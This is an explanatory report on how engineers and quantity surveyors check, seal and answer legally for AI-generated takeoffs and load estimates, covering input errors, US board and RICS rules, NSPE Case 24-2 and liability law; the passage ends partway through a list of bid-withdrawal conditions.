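# Professional sign-off and error checking for AI-generated engineering estimates

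## Takeoffs, load estimates and the people who sign them

A takeoff is a list of quantities (areas, lengths, counts) that an estimator measures from construction drawings to price or order work. A load estimate is a calculation of what a structure or building system must carry or supply, such as the weight on a floor, the heat that a cooling plant must remove or the electrical demand of a kitchen. Estimators, quantity surveyors and engineers now hand part of this work to AI, but people remain responsible for the result. In sign-off, a named professional accepts responsibility for a document by seal, signature or written statement.

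### From drawing to price

An estimator prepares a quantity takeoff from construction drawings, which show a building at a stated scale. The estimator traces the outline of each carpeted room, measures the length of each wall, counts the door symbols and records the quantities in a table of line items. *Testing AI Accuracy in Quantity Takeoff* (Sadeh, Geloso and Todorov, 2026) gives the general contractor's takeoff for a two-storey, 16,000-square-foot academic building at Utica University in New York. Its line items include 5,399 square feet of carpet, 3,008 square feet of brick and 12 doors of a single type.

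To price the carpet line, the estimator adds an allowance for offcuts, say 5%, which brings the order to about 5,670 square feet. At an assumed $5 per square foot for material and labour, the line costs roughly $28,300. The estimator prices every other line the same way, then adds site costs, overheads, a reserve for surprises and profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook, 2002-03 Edition* (2002) explained that owners and managers rely on such figures to bid for contracts. The figures also depend on location and any special machinery.

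An error in a quantity carries directly into the price. A contractor who measures too much tends to lose the job to a lower bidder, while one who measures too little may win it but then has to buy the missing material out of the profit.

### Load estimates

Structural engineers classify the loads on a building by their source. Dead load is the weight of the building itself, including fixed equipment such as tanks and ducts. Live load comes from use and occupancy, such as people, furniture and stored goods. Snow, wind and earthquakes add further loads. US engineers take the rules for all of these from the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, known as ASCE 7. The International Building Code, the model for most local building codes in the United States, adopts the standard by reference.

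Engineers multiply each load by a factor that allows for uncertainty, then add the loads in several combinations, because the heaviest crowd is unlikely to arrive at the same moment as the heaviest snow. For an ordinary floor, the combination that usually decides the design is 1.2D + 1.6L, where D is the dead load and L the live load. It appears in *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024), a course from the International Code Council, which publishes the code. Live load gets the larger factor because a room's future contents are harder to predict than the weight of its concrete. The engineer then multiplies the combined load by the floor area that each beam supports, sizes the beam, and carries the load down through columns to the foundations, so an error in the initial load affects each of these later steps.

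Heating and cooling estimates add up the heat a building loses and gains. The heat that escapes through a wall in winter equals U × A × ΔT, where U is the rate at which that type of wall conducts heat, A is its area, and ΔT is the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. A wall of 1,000 square feet with a U-value of 0.06 loses 3,600 British thermal units an hour when it is 70°F inside and 10°F outside. For cooling, the engineer also adds sunlight through the windows, outdoor air, and the heat that people, lights and machines give off. A system that is too small cannot keep the building at the right temperature on the hottest or coldest days. One that is far too large costs more, switches on and off too often, and removes less moisture from the air.

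In an electrical estimate, the engineer lists everything that will draw power and multiplies each group's load by a demand factor, because the equipment in a group rarely all runs at full power at once. Ten 5-kilowatt ovens have a connected load of 50 kilowatts, so with a demand factor of 0.6 the engineer plans for 30 kilowatts. The total for all groups determines the size of the cables, transformer and utility connection.

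All of these calculations start from measured dimensions and the use of each room, so every load estimate includes a takeoff.

### Who signs

State law governs engineers in the United States, and California's is broadly typical. Under the *Professional Engineers Act* (BPELSG, 2025), as published by the state licensing board, a licensed engineer must sign, seal and date all final civil, electrical and mechanical engineering calculations. Civil engineering here includes structural work, and mechanical engineering includes heating and refrigeration. Drafts need only the engineer's name, license number and a label such as "preliminary". The engineer who seals the work must also have been in responsible charge of it, meaning that they directed and controlled it. The statute counts preparing computerized data for a civil design as civil engineering, so using software for a calculation does not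 exempt it from the licensing requirement.

This duty has exceptions. Anyone in California may draw plans for a wood-framed house of up to two storeys and a basement, although the building official must require a licensed engineer or architect where part of the structure departs from conventional framing rules. A licensed contractor may also design the electrical or mechanical systems it will install. The same cooling calculation that a consulting engineer would have to seal can therefore be used without an engineer's seal if the installing contractor prepares it.

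Practice also varies between states. In *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 4* (2025), the engineer Kevin O'Beirne advises that engineering calculations always need a professional in responsible charge and almost always need a seal when they go to a permitting authority. Software has made the seal easier to forget because many calculations are never printed. O'Beirne recommends sealing a PDF of the finished calculation, since anyone with access to a live spreadsheet can change it after the engineer has signed.

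A seal does not mean that the answer is right. Under California law, an engineer who "certifies" something is giving a professional opinion, not a guarantee. If the opinion turns out to be wrong, a court will usually ask whether the engineer met the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence it expects of a reasonable member of the profession in the same circumstances.

Cost estimators in the United States work under much lighter rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cost Estimators* counts 226,400 of them in 2025, across manufacturing as well as construction, and reports that they typically enter the job with a bachelor's degree and receive some months of training at work. Two career guides, Truity's *Cost Estimator* and Vault's *Cost Estimators*, describe certification as voluntary, though some employers insist on it. An estimator's takeoff usually carries no seal, and the incentive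 to get it right is that the employer loses money on errors.

In the United Kingdom, quantity surveyors do much of this work. They often measure the job for the client and issue a bill of quantities, a list that every bidder prices, so all the bids use the same takeoff. Anyone may use the title "quantity surveyor", but only suitably qualified members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) may call themselves chartered quantity surveyors. RICS can discipline or expel them for breaking its rules of conduct, so they answer to a professional body for their measurements, unlike most American estimators.

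### The AI tools

The longest-established AI tools in this field measure drawings by computer vision, software that picks out objects and regions in an image. With one of them, Togal AI, which Sadeh and colleagues tested, the user uploads the plans as PDFs and selects the relevant sheets. The software marks and measures the building elements it detects, and the user corrects the markings and exports the quantities. The tool counts doors and windows by recognizing symbols and text labels, but to measure an area it has to locate the boundary, which is harder and therefore less accurate on a façade with offsets and changes of material than on a rectangular ceiling. The tool is attractive because it saves time. In an undergraduate estimating course that Sadeh and colleagues cite, it cut the time for a takeoff by 51%.

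Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work from descriptions. An engineer can paste in a specification and ask for the design load on a floor, and the model will choose the values, set out the formula and calculate an answer, sometimes by writing and running a short program. In early trials, GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced reasonable but inconsistent cost estimates, according to work that Sadeh and colleagues review. Current models are far stronger, but they still have to choose a live load before multiplying it by 1.6, and a reader may overlook that choice in the middle of a page of correct working.

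Agents, which are language models that operate other software over many steps, go further. Given a building model and a brief, an agent can extract the dimensions, write the input file for a structural or energy simulation program, run the program, read the results, resize the beams that fail and draft the report. The simulation program does the arithmetic reliably, but the agent makes many choices about the program's inputs, and the engineer never sees most of them unless the agent records them and the engineer reads the record.

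### Input errors

An arithmetic error is a mistake in the calculation, such as adding 84 and 160 and getting 234. Anyone who repeats the sum will find it, and computers rarely make it. An input error is a mistake in the information used for the calculation, such as the scale, span or room use. It makes the answer wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, so repeating the sum with the same inputs won't reveal it.

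A wrong scale is the classic takeoff error. Suppose an architect draws a plan at a quarter of an inch to the foot, but the estimator's software is set to an eighth of an inch to the foot. A room that measures 5 by 7.5 inches on the sheet is really 20 by 30 feet, but the software calculates 40 by 60. Every length doubles and every area quadruples, so 600 square feet of flooring becomes 2,400, while the door count stays correct. An estimator would probably notice a whole building at four times its size, but a single misread sheet is harder to notice. If ten sheets cover equal areas and the software misreads one, the total area comes out 30% too high, which an estimator could mistake for the result of an expensive design.

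The same mistake in the other direction endangers a structure. The bending force in the middle of a simple, evenly loaded beam grows with the square of the span, so an engineer who enters 15 feet for a 30-foot beam designs for a quarter of the actual bending force.

The other major input is room use. The amended edition of the Unified Facilities Criteria's *Structural Engineering* (2023), a US military design manual, reprints the live loads of the 2024 International Building Code. Offices need at least 50 pounds per square foot (psf), and the lobbies and first-floor corridors of the same building need 100. For a lobby floor with a dead load of 70 psf, the correct design load is 1.2 × 70 + 1.6 × 100 = 244 psf. If the engineer or the software treats the lobby as an office, the result is 1.2 × 70 + 1.6 × 50 = 164 psf, which is 33% too low.

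A careful designer's error would be somewhat smaller. According to the International Code Council course, the code also requires an allowance of at least 15 psf for movable partitions in office buildings, but waives it where the live load is 80 psf or more. With the allowance, the mistaken office design comes to 188 psf, a shortfall of 23%.

| What the designer assumed | Live load (psf) | Design load (psf) | Shortfall |
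|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby (correct) | 100 | 244 | none |
| Office, with partition allowance | 65 | 188 | 23% |
| Office, partition allowance forgotten | 50 | 164 | 33% |

The floor might stand for years in any of these cases. Without the safety factors, the full code load on the lobby is 70 + 100 = 170 psf. A floor designed for 244 psf has a 44% margin above that load, and one designed for 188 psf has 11%. A floor designed for 164 psf has no margin from the load factors, only the separate reserve that codes build into the strength of materials. The error reduces the margin without causing cracks or sagging on an ordinary day, so the building shows little sign of it.

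### Checks and the people who make them

Reading through someone's working is a good way to find arithmetic errors, but finding input errors takes an independent check that reaches the answer by a separate route. For the flooring, a checker could compare the total with the floor area in the architect's room schedule. For the lobby, the checker would go back to the architect's plan, see what the room is for and look up the load again.

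When there is too much to check, reviewers may check only a dip sample, a randomly chosen subset of the outputs. How well this works depends partly on the detection rate, the share of errors in the checked work that the checker finds, and also on the kind of error. A wrong scale is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction across many items, so comparing a single measured wall with its written dimension can reveal the problem for a whole sheet. An isolated error, such as one mislabelled room among 400, can be found only if the sample includes that room.

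Working with a machine changes how people check. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it is usually right. Automation bias means giving an automated output too much weight. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when an estimator accepts the 2,400 square feet of flooring. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an estimator never notices a room that the software left unmarked. Teachers on the Togal AI course similarly worried that students would skip the critical review once results appeared automatically.

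AI safety researchers face a broader form of this problem. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people with limited time or skill supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check in full. Engineers and surveyors who sign AI-generated estimates already work under these limits.

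## What the rules require before signing

Most of the law on signing engineering work predates AI tools and does not mention them. A US engineer who seals an AI-generated load estimate must have been in responsible charge of the work, just as if a junior colleague had produced it. Since 2025, several professional bodies have also published texts about AI, in which "must" and "shall" normally mark a duty and "should" marks advice. But a "must" is binding only if the body that wrote it has authority over the reader, which several of these bodies lack.

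### Responsible charge

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, drafts model laws and rules for states to copy. Its model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership society, accepts that definition and makes it more demanding. It requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion and to make the engineering decisions personally or through others working under the engineer's direction. An engineer who only reviews finished documents, without having helped develop them, is not in responsible charge.

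State rules differ in wording and detail. The American Bar Association's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018) lists four conditions that an Alabama engineer must meet and document. First, the client must bring the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. Second, the engineer must supervise the preparation of the documents and have input before they are complete. Third, the engineer must review the final version. Fourth, the engineer must have the authority to make any necessary changes and must make them. The Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures* allows engineers to seal only work that they did or directly supervised, plus standards and guideline specifications that they have reviewed and selected.

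These rules cover calculations as well as drawings. The NCEES model rules, quoted by the Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024), call for a seal on final calculations whenever an engineer presents them to a client or a public agency. Alabama has adopted nearly the same wording, so an engineer who emails a final load estimate to a client there must seal it, even if no drawing goes with it.

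None of these rules specifies how many figures the engineer should recheck. For work by human staff, the older rules leave that to the judgement of a supervisor who knows the people and the job.

### What US boards ask of engineers who use AI

In 2025 NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees the following January with a covering letter, published as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, licensed professionals must not use AI to work outside their competence. They must also assess AI outputs critically and perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before using them. The statement also recommends, with the word "should", that AI results be verifiable and have a clear record of the methods, data sources and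 assumptions behind them.

NCEES does not define an independent check. The requirement is strong if it means reaching the answer by a separate method. But an engineer could also take it to mean that someone other than the AI reads carefully through its working, which would often miss a wrong scale or room use. Documentation matters too, because a checker who cannot see which live load the software assumed has to reconstruct it before checking it. It is odd that NCEES uses a weaker verb for documentation than for the check that depends on it.

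The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its own *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on 16 July 2025. A licensee who uses AI "shall" keep responsible charge over all aspects of the work, exercise direct control, oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Licensees also "shall" protect the integrity of the data they give to an AI system, which includes using only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete.

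Much of the practical detail is worded as recommendations. The licensee "should" take a direct part in reviewing both work in progress and the final product, know the project well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and keep records of calculations, inputs and outputs. A later passage on record keeping omits the "should", so a prudent licensee would treat the records as compulsory. Under that passage, licensees are to keep comprehensive records, including their assessments of the AI tools, in a form that supports their claim of responsible charge.

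To meet the reproduction requirement, an engineer must be able to redo the work without AI, but doesn't have to actually redo it. For example, it is enough that the engineer could measure 400 rooms by hand, or work out the beam loads with a calculator and the code. This is a good safeguard against people working beyond their competence, because someone who cannot size a beam cannot properly seal one that an AI sized. However, it helps catch errors only when the engineer repeats some of the work. The requirement rules out only AI programs, so an engineer could use ordinary simulation software to reproduce a cooling load.

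The duty to verify inputs also leaves some errors uncaught. The correct live load for the office lobby described earlier was 100 psf. Suppose the engineer gives a language model an accurate floor plan and dead load, but the model picks a live load of 50 psf for the lobby. Because the inputs are correct, the engineer will find the error only by validating the output, which the guidelines also call for, or by reading a record of what the tool assumed.

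### The RICS standard

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), written for RICS, sets out far more detailed duties for surveyors. The standard has applied to all RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026 (RICS, 2026). Nearly everything in it is a "must", which RICS uses for mandatory requirements, rather than a "should", which it uses for best practice to which a member may find an acceptable alternative.

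The standard covers AI outputs that have a material impact on a surveying service. Examples include a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report, a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. A takeoff that a surveyor uses to prepare a bill of quantities would clearly qualify. Surveyors who decide that their use of AI has a material impact must record that decision and their reasons.

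The surveyor must then use professional judgement to decide whether the output is reliable, and record the decision in writing. The record must state the assumptions, the main concerns and the reason for each, whether anything could lessen them, and whether the output is fit for its intended purpose. For an AI takeoff, a surveyor might write that the takeoff relies on the scale printed on each sheet, that the brick areas are doubtful because the façade has many offsets, that a hand measurement of two elevations came within 3%, and that the quantities are accurate enough for a budget but not for ordering bricks. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for the use of the output. If the surveyor concludes that nobody can reasonably use the output for its intended purpose, they must tell the client in writing.

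Firms have separate duties. Before using an AI system with a material impact, a firm must consider the alternatives and the consequences of an error, and record why AI is the most appropriate tool for the job. It must ask outside suppliers in writing about matters such as known gaps in the training data and the extent of the supplier's liability. If a supplier does not answer, the firm must enter the resulting risks in a risk register. The register lists each risk with its likelihood, its impact, a plan for managing it and a rating such as red, amber or green. Responsible staff must review the register at least quarterly. Individual surveyors must keep up their knowledge of AI and, since January 2026, complete at least an hour of structured training a year on data, technology and AI, according to Building.

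Before starting work, the surveyor must tell clients in writing when and why they will use AI. The contract documents must identify the parts of the service that involve AI and explain how a client can contest its use, seek redress or, if possible, opt out. They must also state the extent of the firm's insurance cover for AI if that information is available. A client can later ask for the reliability decisions.

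The standard relaxes the requirement for a written decision when work is automated or high-volume. Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally unnecessary and disproportionate to scrutinise every output of such work. Members and firms must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals. Firms remain accountable for every output, including those they did not check.

The standard gives no sample size, interval or tolerable error rate, and no procedure for handling a mistake found in a sample. This is because it is a conduct standard without technical detail, which RICS will review regularly, according to *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026). RICS leaves firms to work out statistically how much confidence a given sample can support.

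It is also unclear what counts as one output. If software measures 400 rooms for a single bill of quantities, the surveyor could treat the bill as one output and write one reliability decision for it, or treat it as 400 automated measurements and check a sample. A firm that runs the same tool on hundreds of projects could even treat each takeoff as one item in a series, so that most takeoffs would get no individual check. The wording does not clearly exclude this last reading, although it would suit repetitive house types much better than one-off buildings.

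Other European bodies have published softer texts. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, advises engineers in its *Advice Note on AI* (2026) to treat AI outputs as preliminary inputs that need verification. It adds that responsibility for sign-off is personal and that engineers cannot delegate it to a tool. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members in the UK and elsewhere calculate heating, cooling and electrical loads, followed in November with a position statement on the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). A working group produced the statement as its first task. The group included engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and representatives of AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to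 shape future of building services*.

### Case 24-2

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), an opinion from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, applies the idea of responsible charge to AI. It considers an anonymous scenario involving Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience. Client W wanted a report on an organic compound that regulators and scientists had begun to worry about as a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

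Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had always relied on a supervisor, Engineer B, to review drafts. Engineer B had just retired, and Engineer A used open-source AI software to write a first draft of the report and AI-assisted drafting tools to produce a preliminary design. The drafting software was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it before.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the result with a few prompts and reviewed it thoroughly, checking key facts against journal articles, searching for phrases online to make sure the text did not copy anyone, and adjusting some of the wording. Engineer A marked the report as a draft, sealed it and sent it without mentioning AI. Engineer A gave the plans a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site.

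Client W found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it, with a highly polished introduction and a data section that needed small edits. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required, so Client W told Engineer A to revise them.

The board had two older opinions to build on. In Case 90-6, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design, whether they prepared the documents themselves or directed other engineers who did. It had also named artificial intelligence as the next step and warned that engineers might use software as a crutch. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as able to design any construction project with a few clicks, then began offering design services without experience in the field. The board found this unethical because technology must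 not replace engineering judgement. It distinguished Engineer A from the CD-ROM buyer because Engineer A was competent in the subject.

The board concluded that Engineer A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A's thorough review kept the document under his or her direction and control, and the board compared it to an engineer's check of an intern's draft. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. The confidentiality finding is weaker than the board suggests. The board treats entering data into an open-source tool as equivalent to making the data public, but "open-source" describes the licence on the program's code. Running such a program on an office computer may disclose nothing, and the scenario does not specify where this one ran.

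On the plans, the board concluded that using the drafting tool was acceptable in itself but that Engineer A had misused it by failing to keep responsible charge. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the AI, as for an intern, then challenge its recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, though the conclusion assumes one on the plans as well.)

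The board's third conclusion was that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, but it encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a large part. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, which held that AI had shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit warranted disclosure. A chartered surveyor in the same position today would have to tell the client in writing before using AI.

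### Checking afterwards and checking a sample

NSPE's definition and the RICS standard appear to conflict. An engineer who only reviews the finished work, however carefully, is not in responsible charge under NSPE's definition, but the RICS standard allows a surveyor to answer for a large body of automated work after examining part of it.

Case 24-2 shows that NSPE is less strict in practice. Engineer A prepared the report and the plans in much the same way, by gathering the client's information, entering it and letting the software produce a draft, with a few extra prompts for the report. The main difference was that Engineer A then checked the report thoroughly and the plans hardly at all. The board found that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, but that the plans had not been under responsible charge. It quoted the sentence about reviewing documents after preparation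 only against the plans. On these facts, entering the data and steering the draft was enough involvement at the start, and the outcome depended on how thoroughly Engineer A reviewed the draft.

That narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it. One person could satisfy both rules, because NSPE's definition deals mainly with when the engineer takes part, while the RICS provision on sampling deals with how many outputs the surveyor examines at the end. Suppose an engineer uses AI to calculate the loads on 400 floor areas. Before the run, the engineer goes through the architect's plans, sets the live load for each type of room and tells the software to list the value it used for every area. Afterwards, the engineer reads the whole list and recalculates a random sample. The engineer has then made the engineering decisions personally and sampled only the repetitive work of applying them.

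The engineer is in a weaker position if the agent chooses the live loads itself. NSPE allows others to make engineering decisions under the engineer's direction and control, and the comparison with an intern suggests that the board would extend this to software. But the board also wants the engineer to consider and challenge the software's recommendations. An engineer who checks 40 of the 400 areas hasn't seen the agent's choices for the other 360, so it is hard to call those choices supervised in NSPE's sense. RICS would still accept checking a sample if the work counted as high-volume.

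RICS's position also contains a tension. *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* places the value of the work in what the surveyor does with an output. An AI system may summarise a lease quickly but miss how an unusual break clause affects the client, so a surveyor must judge the summary. If the surveyor checks a batch of a thousand leases by dip sample, only the summaries in the sample get that judgement. The sample can show whether the system usually does well, but the unusual clause may be in a lease that nobody checked.

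### Whether an engineer can adopt software's work

Several states let an engineer seal work that somebody else prepared. Under the New Mexico Administrative Code's *Seal of Licensee*, as it stood in September 2024, an engineer may do this only if another licensed engineer has already sealed the documents. The engineer must first review them and make whatever tests, calculations or changes are needed to establish that the work is sound. This review can take place entirely after the work is finished, but the rule doesn't cover an AI calculation that no licensed engineer has sealed, because software can't hold a licence or seal the work itself.

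Alabama similarly lets an engineer seal documents after reviewing them "in sufficient depth" to take responsibility for them, but only if another licensed engineer or surveyor prepared them. Texas lets an engineer correct or complete another licence holder's work when a client engages the engineer to do so. These rules make sense because one accountable professional is taking over from another, but an engineer who seals AI output is the first person accountable for it.

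Texas also lets engineers seal standards and guideline specifications they did not write. An AI-generated calculation would not fit that exception, because the rule covers published material that carries the issuing body's name, and a load estimate for one building is not a standard.

The rule for successor engineers comes closest to covering AI-generated designs. In the Alabama Administrative Code, it applies when the original engineer is unavailable, when an engineer from another jurisdiction sealed the design, or when the work adapts a standard design to a new site. The third case does not expressly require that a licensed engineer drew up the standard design, so someone might try to use it for an AI-generated template. Doing so would save little work. According to the American Bar Association survey, the successor must redo all the professional services, including calculations and code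 research, and can keep only non-professional work such as drafting. ACEC's *NC PE Board Successor Engineer Guidance* describes the same requirement in North Carolina. An engineer who did all this for an AI-generated design would have checked it independently and very thoroughly.

So the adoption rules do not let engineers seal unlicensed software's work after only reviewing it. Engineers have to treat the software as a tool, or its output as a subordinate's draft, and show that they directed the work. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026) records an opinion that draws a comparable line for steel fabricators. A fabricator who turns the engineer's connection designs into shop drawings is not practising engineering, but one who designs the connections is, and needs a licensed engineer in responsible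 charge of them. The opinion does not mention AI, but if the same line applied to an AI agent that designs connections, a licensed engineer would have to be in responsible charge of that design and seal it.

In the same Idaho document, a county building official asked whether an unlicensed plans examiner could perform calculations to verify an engineer's design. The board answered that verifying a calculation, "i.e. to check the math", is not the practice of engineering. The answer was meant to tell officials what their unlicensed staff may do, and the question did not involve AI. But if checking the math is not engineering, an engineer who signs an AI calculation after doing only that would struggle to show professional control over it.

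In November 2006, the board reviewed an earlier inquiry from a building official in the same county. The official said engineers often listed the correct design criteria on a cover page but used different figures in the calculations, an input error that repeating the arithmetic would not catch. The official also asked whether someone always needs an engineering degree to give structural software good input. The board declined to answer without knowing which provisions of the building code applied.

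### Which texts bind, and how boards enforce them

State statutes and administrative rules bind every engineer licensed in the state. The RICS standard binds RICS members and regulated firms. RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary proceedings and expects courts to do the same, which matters for deciding who pays. The other texts are less binding than their wording suggests.

| Text | Force | Main demand on the signer |
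|---|---|---|
| State sealing rules | Binding on licensees | Responsible charge of the work |
| Pullinger and Rowlands (RICS standard) | Binding on members and regulated firms | Written reliability decision, or dip samples for high-volume work |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines that interpret a binding rule | Ability to reproduce the output without AI |
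| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Recommendation to boards and licensees | Independent checks before use |
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Ethics opinion of a membership society | Scrutiny at least equal to that for human work |

North Carolina's guidelines are the hardest to classify as binding or advisory. They cite a binding state rule that nobody may seal work without having been in responsible charge of it, but no rule for the board's own interpretation that responsible charge requires an engineer who uses AI to be able to reproduce the output. A licensee could dispute that interpretation, but the board also decides disciplinary cases. Idaho's position is clearer. Its board told licensees that the NCEES statement was not part of Idaho law or rule, and the board's guidance document, which includes the opinion on checking the math, carries a notice that it lacks the force of law.

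Almost none of these rules apply to American cost estimators, because the rules on responsible charge don't cover a takeoff that needs no seal. If the estimator is a chartered quantity surveyor, however, the whole RICS standard applies to the same takeoff.

No licensing board appears to have published a disciplinary decision over AI-generated work yet. Recent cases about seals involve older kinds of misconduct. The Oklahoma Attorney General approved fines of $20,000 each on a firm and one of its engineers after a former employee's seal appeared on a permit application that the employee had neither prepared nor authorised (*Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A*, 2026). The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) found that a Houston engineer had broken the rule against sealing work that the engineer neither did nor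 directly supervised. The US Virgin Islands board suspended two licences for six months because one engineer had let another use his seal on land surveys he had not reviewed (Gilbert, *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, 2026). Boards can also restrict what an engineer may work on, or order further education or a new examination. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) lists these among the board's powers in North Carolina.

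In such cases the board only has to establish that the owner of the seal did not supervise the work. But an engineer who seals a faulty AI estimate will usually have played some part in producing it, such as uploading the drawings, writing the prompts and reading the result. The board would have to decide whether that amounted to control. Its best evidence would be the records of inputs, outputs and checks that North Carolina now tells its licensees to keep.

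## Who pays when a signed estimate is wrong

A licensing board can fine an engineer or suspend a licence, but it doesn't repay the people who lost money. They have to seek compensation through contracts, negligence law and insurance. When an engineer's calculation is wrong, somebody else usually loses money, so the main legal question is whether that person can recover it from the engineer. A contractor usually bears the loss from its own wrong takeoff, and will want to get out of the bid or pass the loss to the software company.

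### A sealed calculation

Suppose an engineer uses a language model to design the office lobby described earlier. The model treats the lobby as an ordinary office, and the engineer seals a floor designed for a load 33% too low. Two years later another engineer notices the error during a refit. Nobody has been hurt, but the owner has to pay a contractor to strengthen the beams.

The owner can sue the engineer for breach of contract, negligence, or both. To prove negligence, the owner must show that the engineer owed a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this caused a loss that courts compensate. An engineer clearly owes a duty to a client, so the argument is usually about the standard of care. The engineer is compared with design professionals of the same discipline working at the same time and place, as the insurance broker Karen Erger explains in NSPE's *The Never-Never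 Land of Professional Liability Insurance* (2026). Each side normally calls an experienced engineer to testify about what they would have done on the same job.

A wrong estimate does not by itself prove negligence. A wrong live load for a lobby would be hard to defend, because a competent engineer looks up the live load for each type of room. An engineer would have a much better defence if they had set the live loads personally, recalculated a random sample and still missed one mislabelled storeroom among 400 rooms, since a careful colleague might have missed it too.

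The engineer can't avoid liability by blaming the model. The fullest treatment of the issue in English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it in July 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and liability* (2026), an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Nobody can be vicariously liable for it either, because vicarious liability means answering for a wrong that another person committed. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

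*Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) lists allegations a client might make about a professional's own conduct, including choosing an unsuitable model, failing to test it and failing to validate its output. American practitioners expect much the same in ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 21 engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers, regulators and technology specialists. The legal and insurance participants said that liability comes from failing to review AI work with reasonable care, and that a model's error becomes a legal problem only when it influences an engineering decision without that review. Their view carries weight because some of them handle claims, but it is a forecast by a small, hand-picked group.

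Engineers can also take on extra liability by contract. An engineer who guarantees a result at a client's request, such as loads accurate to within 2%, owes compensation for missing the target even after taking all reasonable care. Professional liability policies exclude liability that exists only because of a contractual promise, so the engineer or the firm would have to pay. Erger's column for NSPE gives another example, a clause that makes the engineer pay for any damage caused "in whole or in part" by the engineer's negligence. An engineer who caused 55% of the damage would owe the client for all of it, but the insurer would cover only that 55%.

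### People outside the contract

Now suppose a café rents part of the lobby and has to close for three months while the contractor strengthens the floor. The café has a lease with the owner but no contract with the engineer, and it has lost only money.

Many American courts would reject the café's negligence claim under the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from recovering purely financial losses through negligence law. English courts take a similar approach but make exceptions, for instance where a professional has assumed responsibility to the person who relied on the work. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost a great many people money. Another is that businesses can protect themselves in their contracts, as the café could have done by negotiating a rent reduction for closures.

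The rule does not stop claims for physical injury. If the floor had collapsed onto the café's customers, they could have sued the engineer without having a contract with him or her. An engineer may therefore owe very large sums for a collapse, but owe a neighbouring business nothing for an error that someone caught in time.

States vary in how strictly they apply the limit. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), California's highest court let a woman sue a notary she had never hired, after she lost an inheritance because he made a mistake in preparing the will. The court weighed factors such as how directly the work was meant to affect her and how foreseeable her loss was.

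### Withdrawing a mistaken bid

If the takeoff software misreads the scale and reports a quarter of the true carpet area, the carpet line priced earlier falls from about $28,300 to about $7,100. A contractor who has signed the contract must usually honor that price, but one who discovers the mistake before the owner accepts the bid may be able to withdraw.

The leading California decision is the state Supreme Court's *M. F. Kemper Const. Co. v. City of L. A.* (1951). Three Kemper employees worked until two in the morning on a sewer piping bid with over a thousand items. When they copied their figures onto a final sheet, they left out a $301,769 item. Kemper bid $780,305, and the next lowest bid was $1,049,592. With the missing item, Kemper's bid would have been $1,082,074 and it would have lost.

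Kemper noticed within hours of the bid opening and told the city, which accepted the bid anyway. The company refused to sign, and the city demanded its bid bond, a guarantee worth at least 10% of the bid. The court sided with the company and set out the conditions for cancelling a bid:

- The mistake is material and does not result from "neglect of a legal duty".
- Holding the bidder to the price would be unconscionable.
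- The other side can go back to its original position.
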